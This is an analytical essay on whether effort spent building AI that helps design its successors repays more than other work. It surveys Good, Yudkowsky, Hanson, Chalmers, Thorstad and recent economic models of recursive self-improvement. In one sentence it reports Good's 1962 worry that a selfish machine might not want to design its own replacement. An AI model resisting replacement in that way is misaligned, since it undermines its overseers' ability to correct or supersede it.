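# Leverage in AI development: whether building a system that can design its successors repays effort more than other work

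## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

The leverage argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that effort spent building AI systems could return far more than the same effort spent on other work, because a sufficiently able system could help design a better one. The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

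Good had sketched the steps three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). People would first build a machine with the mental potential of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce the equal of a human baby, and a little more money would produce the equal of Newton as a baby. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

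The inference is also a claim about returns on effort, and that claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion. An engineer who improves a bridge may learn something that helps with the next one, but the bridge itself does not help build it. Someone who improves a system that can design its successors gets a better system and also a head start on whatever that system designs next, including its successor. Yudkowsky (2013) called this kind of return "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

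Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team makes an AI system one unit better. The improved system then makes its successor (the next AI system, designed wholly or partly by the present one) half a unit better than it would otherwise have been. That half unit yields a further quarter, and so on, for a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. If each system passes on nine tenths of its gain instead of half, the total is 10. If it passes on the whole gain or more, the total grows without limit, which is roughly the case Good had in mind. In the first two cases the gains shrink toward zero and there is no explosion, but the team's effort still returns two or ten times its immediate result.

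Leverage is the gain from a unit of effort spent on AI development divided by the gain from the same effort spent on something else, so a high return on AI work doesn't by itself make AI the best place for the effort. If AI work returns tenfold, its leverage is 10 when the alternative returns only the effort put in, 2 when the alternative returns fivefold, and 0.5 when the alternative is a malaria programme that returns twentyfold. The alternative's return can change too, because an AI system that helps to design chips may also help to design drugs, which would raise the return on effort in medicine. Both gains have to be in the same unit, so a shorter training run counts only for the benefit people eventually get from it.

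### What has to be true

Six assumptions lie between Good's premise and a very high return on effort:

1. An AI system can do the research that made it, or most of that research.
2. Better systems do that research better.
3. Improvements do not get harder to find faster than the researchers improve.
4. The other things that research uses, such as chips, data and electricity, do not run short.
5. One system can produce the next in a short time.
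6. The gains carry over to things that people value outside AI research.

The first two claims follow almost entirely from Good's definition, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. Yudkowsky quotes a stronger version of the second from the philosopher David Chalmers, who called it the "proportionality thesis". Under this thesis, a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. That is a substantial claim, and it doesn't follow from any definition of "ultraintelligent".

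The third and fourth assumptions make Good's "unquestionably" doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote his sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and answer that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process is held up by some input the machines cannot supply. The editor of Good's 1962 essay had already made a similar point in a closing note, which said that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, and gave psychical research as the example. Good allowed in the same essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not.

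*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasizes generation time, the time needed to get from one system to an improved successor. Generation time matters to the return on effort as well as to explosions, because effort invested elsewhere can also compound. A gain that takes ten years to reach the next system therefore has to be much larger than one that takes ten weeks to be equally worthwhile.

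The sixth is easy to overlook because the word "intelligence" makes it sound as if a gain in one area is a gain in all of them. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better ways of building AI, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not, for instance because practical work outside AI needs data that nobody has collected. An AI developer in that position would see very rapid progress in its own research but much less in other businesses.

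These assumptions can hold to different degrees. A literal explosion requires all of the first five to hold strongly and for a long time. A leverage of 2 or 3 requires much less, as the half-unit example shows, but it always requires the sixth to hold to some degree.

### How an AI model is made and improved

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the network a vast amount of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which developers then train further. One important method for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check,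 and when it succeeds, the training makes it more likely to produce similar text in future. Computer code is easy to check this way, and AI developers write a lot of it, so the method improves a skill that is directly useful for developing AI. Salvaggio doubts that the other abilities research requires will improve along with coding.

Developers can improve a model by changing several things. The most visible is computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips. Some compute trains the model that the public uses. Some runs finished models, which is called inference, and these now include models that work as programmers and assistants inside the companies that make them. A large part is experiment compute, which tests research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 per cent of the research and development compute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,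 went into final training runs, while the other 90 per cent went into training that did not directly produce a public model.

The algorithms are the design of the network, the training procedure, and the many tricks that make both more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. One measure, used by Cunningham and colleagues, is the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms therefore work much like more chips. If efficiency doubles, the same machines can train a model that would previously have taken twice as many.

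AI development also depends on data and people. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the staff's work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, run the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up around a third of the cost of training a model.

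The feedback in the leverage argument runs through these inputs. Better algorithms yield a more capable model, which helps the staff find better algorithms. The strength of this feedback depends on how much each step responds to the one before it, which economists measure with elasticities.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory adds 1 per cent to its experiment compute, changes nothing else, and finds improvements 0.5 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 over a wide range, the output is proportional to the input raised to the power 0.5, so doubling the compute multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The laboratory would have to quadruple its compute to double the rate.

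Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent, then the efficiency gain speeds up research by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities all the way around the loop, and allowing for the rising difficulty of each new improvement, gives the loop strength. When outside inputs such as staff and computing power stay fixed, a loop strength above 1 means that progress keeps speeding up, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. If the loop strength is below 1, growth slows down, though each gain still brings some further gain. This threshold comes from a standard growth equation in the economics of research.

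A loop strength measured today may not hold next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building much more than others, so progress may come in spurts that stall when the parts AI helps less with become the bottleneck.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, explains it as one AI system designing and creating a better one, which creates a better one still, and so on. People can accept this definition and still disagree about whether the process has started.

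Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found writers using the term "recursive self-improvement" in at least three ways. Some apply it to any feedback from the abilities of models to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. A third group, which includes Anthropic, uses it to mean that AI does the whole job without people. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's new code and is speeding up the development of its own successors, but states in the same document that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, although by the first definition it clearly has.

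Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has tried to keep both meanings of recursive self-improvement by distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. Cunningham (2026) quotes this distinction in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of some thirty publications since Good's.

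The "self" in "self-improvement" is ambiguous, since a new model is usually a different object from the one that helped make it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word to mean only that the process of improvement builds on its own results, whether it produces a new system or changes an existing one. Good allowed for both possibilities. He worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

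This report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the inclusive sense, to mean AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. The term doesn't imply that people are no longer involved or that progress is accelerating. This sense is the most useful for a question about returns because it leaves open how large the feedback is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term in much the same way and explicitly includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fade.

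Automation is also distinct from acceleration. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow because the remaining ideas are so hard, or it could keep its whole staff and see progress accelerate. This report uses "intelligence explosion" in Good's sense, to mean a series of successors that quickly leaves human intelligence far behind. Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, in mathematical terms, as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time, which few people expect of any physical machine.

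### Four views of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known later proponent of Good's position. In a short 2007 talk, he compared intelligence to a pen balanced on its end, arguing that even a small improvement makes the process accelerate. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson replied that tools that help make better tools are nothing new, and that such bouts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. A more recent group, which includes Tom Davidson and several academic economists, treats the dispute as one about measurable quantities. In the summary that Cunningham quotes, growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to take more research than the last. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Cunningham also quotes,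 grant that software research might become self-reinforcing, but they expect most of the value of AI to come from automating work across the whole economy.

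## Why a designer of minds might repay effort more than anything else

### The last invention and its price

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He expected machines to do the inventing after that. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) had already predicted that once a machine could design a better one, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer have to work. In his 1962 essay, Good expected medicine to make "giant strides every month" from then on. If he was right, effort spent on the machine also advances medicine and every other field of research, and it could achieve more than working on any of them directly.

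B. V. Bowden raised the obvious objection, cost, on British television in August 1962, when he said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for twice the money, in which case the second half of the budget would buy vastly more than the first. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. He came closest to giving a reason in his 1962 essay, where he noted that evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby and that only the last million involved human forms, which would mean that most of the difficulty lies in reaching the intelligence of a lizard.

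Good also tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth in money. C. F. Carter, a writer on economic growth, had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good took this sum as a unit and suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. That is £10^17, roughly a thousand times what the world now produces in a year. He reckoned that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each, but he doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. If the machine is worth a megakeynes, spending a millikeynes breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

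Almost any project looks worthwhile on those terms, so the megakeynes needs a closer look. Good wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant. If success were equally likely to be worth plus or minus a megakeynes, its expected value would be zero, and spending even a millikeynes on it would be too much. The megakeynes is also the value of having the machine at all, whereas a donor whose £100 million brings it one year closer has bought only one year of its benefits. That year could still be worth an enormous sum, but much less than a megakeynes.

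### From a valuation to a plan

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed that people set out to create an intelligence greater than any human's, an event it called the "Singularity". They would first build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, and then to use its increased intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky wanted a nonprofit institute to organise the work, and thought a couple of dozen people could probably finish it if they had unlimited time.

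He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology would otherwise give people the means to destroy humanity first. His case for haste therefore rested on a race between two technologies and had little to do with a high return on effort. The details of the plan do include a reinvestment argument. The first product would be an AI that helped programmers find errors and write software more cheaply. Companies would pay for it, outside programmers would improve it, and the core research would become "more like flying and less like wading through molasses". He also used the phrase "force multiplier", but for open-source software, in which volunteers supply ideas as well as labour.

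Both target dates passed without a seed AI. Yudkowsky had revised the plan long before then to say that a small private team might succeed with fewer resources than he had first thought. He argued more fully for such large returns in his 2013 report.

### Putting the gains back into the brain

Farming, writing, science and computers all made people more productive, and people used part of the gain to make further discoveries. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could use it to grow a larger brain, speed up their neurons or improve the algorithms that their neural circuits run, so people design computer chips with essentially the same brain that designed the plough. An AI could improve its own design as well as its knowledge and tools, so he expects it to grow much faster than human civilisation has. This is also his answer to Hanson's objection in *Fund UberTool?* about tools that improve one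 another, because in the case Yudkowsky describes, the toolmaker improves too.

Someone with spare computing power could use it to run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky expects more minds to give the lowest return and better design the highest. To illustrate this, he says that no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output. Employers today can only add more minds, because they can hire another researcher but not one with three times the cranial volume. If he is right about the order, economic history is a record of the least productive of the four investments. He admits to "considerable handwaving" in comparing four times as many researchers with researchers whose brains are four times as large.

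He also thinks minds could go well beyond the human level. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and pass signals along at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. People are also bad at many things that are easy for a machine, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers in their heads. After subtracting the people who aren't scientists, the scientists who duplicate each other's work and the hours lost to bureaucracy, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective thinking as civilisation applies to the relevant problems. This matters a great deal for leverage because it would make the cost small as well as the gain large, but it depends on algorithms that nobody had written.

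### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky illustrates returns on cognitive reinvestment with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. Fermi controlled k with a rod covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Each time his team drew the rod out another six inches, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. He then had it drawn out another twelve inches, which raised k to 1.0006, and the count kept doubling every two minutes. He shut the pile down after 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times.

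The levelling off corresponds to an AI system that passes on only part of its gain to its successor. Below k = 1, each neutron added from outside leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total before its chain dies out, which is 50 neutrons at k = 0.98 and 100 at k = 0.99. Anyone estimating the return on an AI project just below the critical point would therefore need a very precise value of k, because an error of one per cent can double or halve the answer.

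Yudkowsky stresses that the reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly partly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946. Had k reached 1.0006 on the "prompt" neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, the prompt gains are those it can reinvest at once by rewriting its software or renting more machines, whereas gains that depend on a new chip factory come slowly. Yudkowsky notes that an investment which returns 100-fold in a year is far worse than one which returns 1.001-fold in an hour, if the investor can keep reinvesting. The hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year.

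Yudkowsky then sorts opinions about AI by their implied k:

- In the "fizzle", k is well below 1, because each step of improvement takes exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work yield log10(1,000) = 3 units of improvement, reinvesting those 3 units raises the total only to log10(1,003), or about 3.001.
- In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the world economy gradually. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
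- In the "explosion", which he expects, prompt k is well above 1.

He says he doesn't intend an argument by analogy, and the two cases do differ. A pile with a constant k above 1 grows by the same percentage in each round, whereas a loop strength above 1, as this report uses the term, is a stronger condition under which the percentage itself keeps rising.

### What human evolution can show

If improvements to a mind became steeply harder to find, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But Yudkowsky gives about 3.2 million years for the step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million for the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He concedes that the named species are arbitrary markers, so he relies more on a second argument, based on brain size.

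The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour the energy saving and the brain would shrink. But the human brain grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better brain algorithms must have increased the benefit of adding a little more brain tissue. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total. For AI, this would mean that better software makes additional hardware more valuable, and vice versa.

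But natural selection favours intelligence only when it leads to more offspring. Brain growth therefore shows that larger brains had become better for reproduction. That could happen because a given amount of brain tissue produced more thinking, which is what the argument about AI depends on, or because the same thinking had become more useful. Once early humans competed mainly with one another, outwitting a neighbour may have led to more offspring than outwitting a deer ever had. Language would have made quick learning more valuable, since there was much more to learn from other people. If people preferred slightly cleverer mates, a tiny mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive one, and Yudkowsky agrees that the evidence should be discounted for this. A richer diet could also have provided the energy for large brains without any change in what they could do.

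He argues against the suggestion that selection simply pushed harder on brains while each improvement achieved less. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and needs some 768 generations to do so among 100,000 individuals. Mutations with much smaller benefits would mostly have vanished, so the benefits cannot have fallen very far. This is a good argument that each improvement had to bring some minimum gain in offspring but, for the reasons just given, it doesn't show that each had to bring a similar minimum gain in intelligence.

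More recent prehistory is also less encouraging for Yudkowsky's argument. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and selection doesn't seem to have favoured larger brains lately. Difficult childbirth explains some of this, but Yudkowsky doubts it explains all of it, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive. He accepts that the return on larger brains, or on thinking itself, may have levelled off.

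The gap between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved may owe a great deal to a single event, crossing the threshold into language. People can pass knowledge on, so discoveries accumulate over centuries and among millions of people. Humans went to the Moon with that advantage as well as better brains. If language produced most of the difference, an AI can't cross that threshold again for another gain of the same size. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours has probably not passed every important threshold, and mentions some that lie ahead, such as rewriting one's own source code. He grants that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain.

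To get from evolution to AI, he "folds in" the curve. Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a pace that didn't depend on how clever the brains were. A self-improving AI would do the work itself, faster as it became more capable. How its growth would unfold depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Let Q be all the improving work done so far, let intelligence be proportional to Q^p, and let the AI work at a rate proportional to its intelligence. Then dQ/dt is proportional to Q^p. If p is below 1, growth slows in percentage terms. If p is 1, growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain every year. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and Q would reach infinity in a finite time if nothing stopped it.

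Yudkowsky describes the hominid curve as "linear or moderately superlinear", which means p is 1 or somewhat more. He says in the same report that rising selection pressure could account for the superlinear part. If so, his evidence fits steady exponential growth about as well as it fits an explosion. That exponential growth might still be very fast, but we can't determine its speed from fossils.

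All of this also supposes that AI designers face a curve no steeper than evolution's. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should have an easier time, because they can aim for a design even if its halfway stages are useless, such as a freely rotating wheel, which evolution has hardly ever produced. That seems right for wheels, but evolution could test its variations on whole populations for millions of years, whereas a laboratory has to pay for every experiment.

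### What chess programs can show

The numbers are cleaner in chess, where Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program for ordinary computers. On the Elo scale of playing strength, he rates Deep Blue at around 2,700 on 11.8 billion arithmetic operations per second, and Deep Rybka 3 at 3,202 on 2.4 billion (2.8 billion in another passage). Under the Elo formula, a player with a 500-point lead should score about 95 per cent of the points in a match. Better software had apparently produced a far stronger player on about a fifth of the computing power, and the programmers' efforts were small compared with what Intel spends on better chips.

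The comparison is rough, because Elo ratings are reliable only within a group of players who play one another, and these two machines never played each other. Deep Blue also did much of its searching on custom chess chips, which a count of floating-point operations leaves out, so the gain from software may be larger than it looks. Yudkowsky's point that good algorithms can be worth more than hardware probably still holds.

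But people wrote Deep Rybka, and its strength at chess did nothing to help them write the next version. In terms of the nuclear pile, its k was zero. The case shows that work on algorithms can produce large gains, but it is very little evidence about reinvestment, where the algorithm itself does that work.

Chess also supplies the best-known example of diminishing returns, though how sharply they seem to diminish depends on the scale used. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed program only a linear gain in Elo rating, which sounds like the fizzle. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of scoring by ten. Measured in odds, each doubling of computing power multiplies the same program's strength by a constant factor, which sounds much better.

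### Chalmers's premises and the thesis beneath them

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ran into the same trouble with rulers when he set out Good's argument as numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one is false. In slightly simplified form they are:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, then within decades there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
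3. If there is that, then within further decades there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The conclusion is that superintelligence is coming, but each premise is qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system from using its ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

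Chalmers argues that people should be able to build human-level AI because evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. He expects AI to then surpass human level because programmers can nearly always improve a program once they have it. For superintelligence, he relies on Good's reasoning that a machine that is better at design than its makers should be able to design something better than itself.

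Being a better designer guarantees an improvement at each step, but the improvement could be very small. Chalmers therefore needs the proportionality thesis, under which design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. He calls it the "most crucial assumption" in the argument. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, as in Chalmers's example of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Every machine in the second series is still more intelligent than its designer, but none comes close to superintelligence.

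Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he thinks proportionality has some plausibility. Among humans, he argues, small differences in design ability can lead to very large differences in the result. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The example is weaker than it looks because Konrad Zuse in Germany and several American teams were building computers in the same period. Without Turing, computers would have arrived anyway, perhaps a little later, and the return on one excellent designer is that difference in time. As a fallback, Chalmers suggests that a modest gain in intelligence could have some of the same effects if it came with a large gain in speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had expected to double at ever shorter intervals.

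Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He asks for a scale that fits ordinary intuitions about what counts as far more intelligent. He also offers a version of the argument that does not refer to intelligence at all. It starts with an ability, such as programming, for which each gain in a system's skill brings at least a proportionate gain in the skill of the best programmer it can create. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, programming ability will take off. He then assumes only that something people want, such as scientific ability, will eventually rise if programming ability rises enough.

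This version is more useful for judging returns because it separates the runaway ability from the benefit. Suppose science improves a hundredfold only when programming improves a thousandfold. If programming improves by 10 per cent a generation, the hundredfold gain in science takes 73 generations instead of 49. Chalmers thinks a link to science is more plausible than a link to happiness, though he suggests that excellent designers might at least be able to create happy systems. He leaves open how strong such links are.

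### The missing numbers

Fermi knew enough about uranium to calculate that his pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has comparable knowledge of minds, and that his model makes only "vague qualitative predictions". He can't say how capable an AI has to be before its self-improvement sustains itself, and he sees hardly any way to estimate whether more computing power alone could take it past that point. He also doesn't work out what the same effort would achieve outside AI, which is needed to measure the leverage.

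The history he collects shows no single pattern either. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, and the power of its chips grew even faster. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law describes the returns on thinking, and proposes that each side write down its curve for those returns and say which historical facts would refute it.

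His own attempt at such a test shows how much the missing numbers matter. He argues that if difficulty rose regularly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have improved chips exponentially, as they did. That would follow if the number of engineers had stayed the same, but Intel's research effort also grew exponentially, and a growing workforce can keep progress steady even while each improvement becomes much harder than the last. Whether AI designers could overcome the rising difficulty depends on how much past progress came from adding researchers.

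## Why AI research might be no different from other research

### Tools that make better tools

Toolmakers have always used tools, and some tools help improve the tools that made them. Hanson started from this fact in 2008, in the posts that open *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). When such a circle of tools is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very fast for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. By his count, at most three storms in human history were large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate much.

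Hanson then asks readers to imagine they are investors. A firm called UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another, and it is asking for millions to push them through such a storm. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements to itself, and go on improving its toolmaking until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify the investment, as with Good's megakeynes. He asks what could convince an investor that UberTool has even a tiny chance.

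In Hanson's view, Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking and working, then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

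Hanson doubts that the team would have gained much from travelling through time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community that builds and uses the tools. If AI is like this, a laboratory with a slightly better system gets only a slight head start, because most of what it needs next will come from other people.

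Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's gains were too small to reinvest. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a tool he expected to make people 20 per cent more productive would make them only 2 per cent more productive, because the hard part happens in the brain, which the tool doesn't change. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that a much larger boost would still prove little. A compiler, which translates programs into a form that machines can run, might make itself 50 per cent faster by processing its own code, but this works only once because the faster version is no better at finding further improvements.

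Engelbart's team also produced very little of the technology it used. If a firm creates 1 per cent of the progress it depends on, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks the result would be different if UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it concedes a lot to Hanson. An AI system that helps with the easy parts of AI research and leaves the hard parts to people is in the same position as the mouse. It is also not enough for a program to work on itself. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program whose rules of thumb could revise one another, for example by changing "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". EURISKO became champion at a war game called Traveller without ever having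 played a human, but its improvements led to too few further improvements, and its progress stalled. Yudkowsky, who brought up the case, blames its lack of the abstract understanding that guides a human search. That is plausible, but it means that self-modification gives a high return only in a system that is already good at research.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether one group could advance faster than the rest of the world, not whether its effort paid off. As Yudkowsky points out, the computer mouse did spread worldwide. The return on the work of Engelbart's small team was probably very large, though most of it went to other people. Engelbart's case is therefore good evidence against UberTool but much weaker evidence against leverage. Hanson's point about small insights still applies to leverage, because if most of them come from outside AI laboratories, work done outside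 may advance AI as much as work done inside. Unlike Engelbart, who couldn't copy his engineers, a company can run many copies of a model, so Hanson's point would be weaker if AI systems could find the small insights themselves.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Hanson compared AI with earlier toolmaking, while the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, looks at the growth rates that an intelligence explosion would need. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that AI systems will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Even exponential growth may be too slow for that. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. Most proponents therefore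 assume faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad's broadest complaint is that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. The complaint applies more to the idea that all the assumptions will keep holding, round after round, than to any one of them. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad finds the same weakness in Chalmers's example of Turing, which comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Even if better designers produced proportionately better systems then, that may no longer hold many rounds later.

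He next objects to the assumption that researchers improve at least as fast as further improvements get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. Drug companies, for instance, got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the easy discoveries would be gone for AI too.

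Hardly anyone disputes that returns diminish, and Thorstad notes that many arguments for an explosion, including one by Davidson, already include this in their models. The disagreement is over whether returns diminish too fast for the feedback to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of an AI system's research ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. The improved system does twice as much research a month, so the next doubling takes 1.5/2, or three quarters, of the time, and progress speeds up even though research has become harder. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research, the next one takes 1.5 times as long and progress slows. Thorstad is right that even mildly diminishing returns add up over many cycles, but so do improvements in the AI systems doing the research.

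His criticism of Bostrom shows how easily the two claims are confused. Bostrom calculates the speed of improvement by dividing the effort applied to a system by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and advances in software. A system twice as capable would then gain twice as much from the same effort, so its recalcitrance would have halved. Once the AI supplies the effort in proportion to its intelligence, the speed of improvement would rise with the square of intelligence, and intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time.

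Thorstad objects that the effort behind chips was not constant, since doubling the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He is right about the history, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than he suggests. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those years, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Each doubling also added twice as many transistors as the last, so the research needed per transistor, which is the measure in Bostrom's definition, still fell more than 100,000-fold. If an AI system's research output doubled whenever chip capacity did, it would grow much faster than the research each doubling required. The objection to Bostrom therefore depends almost entirely on another of Thorstad's claims, that doubling the hardware falls far short of doubling the intelligence.

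That claim casts doubt on the assumption that better systems are correspondingly better at research. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts anyone would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. The contrast depends partly on the scale used to measure performance, as with Elo ratings in chess. But inferring growth in intelligence from a hardware trend requires a measure of intelligence for which such numbers make sense, and Thorstad says nobody has supplied one.

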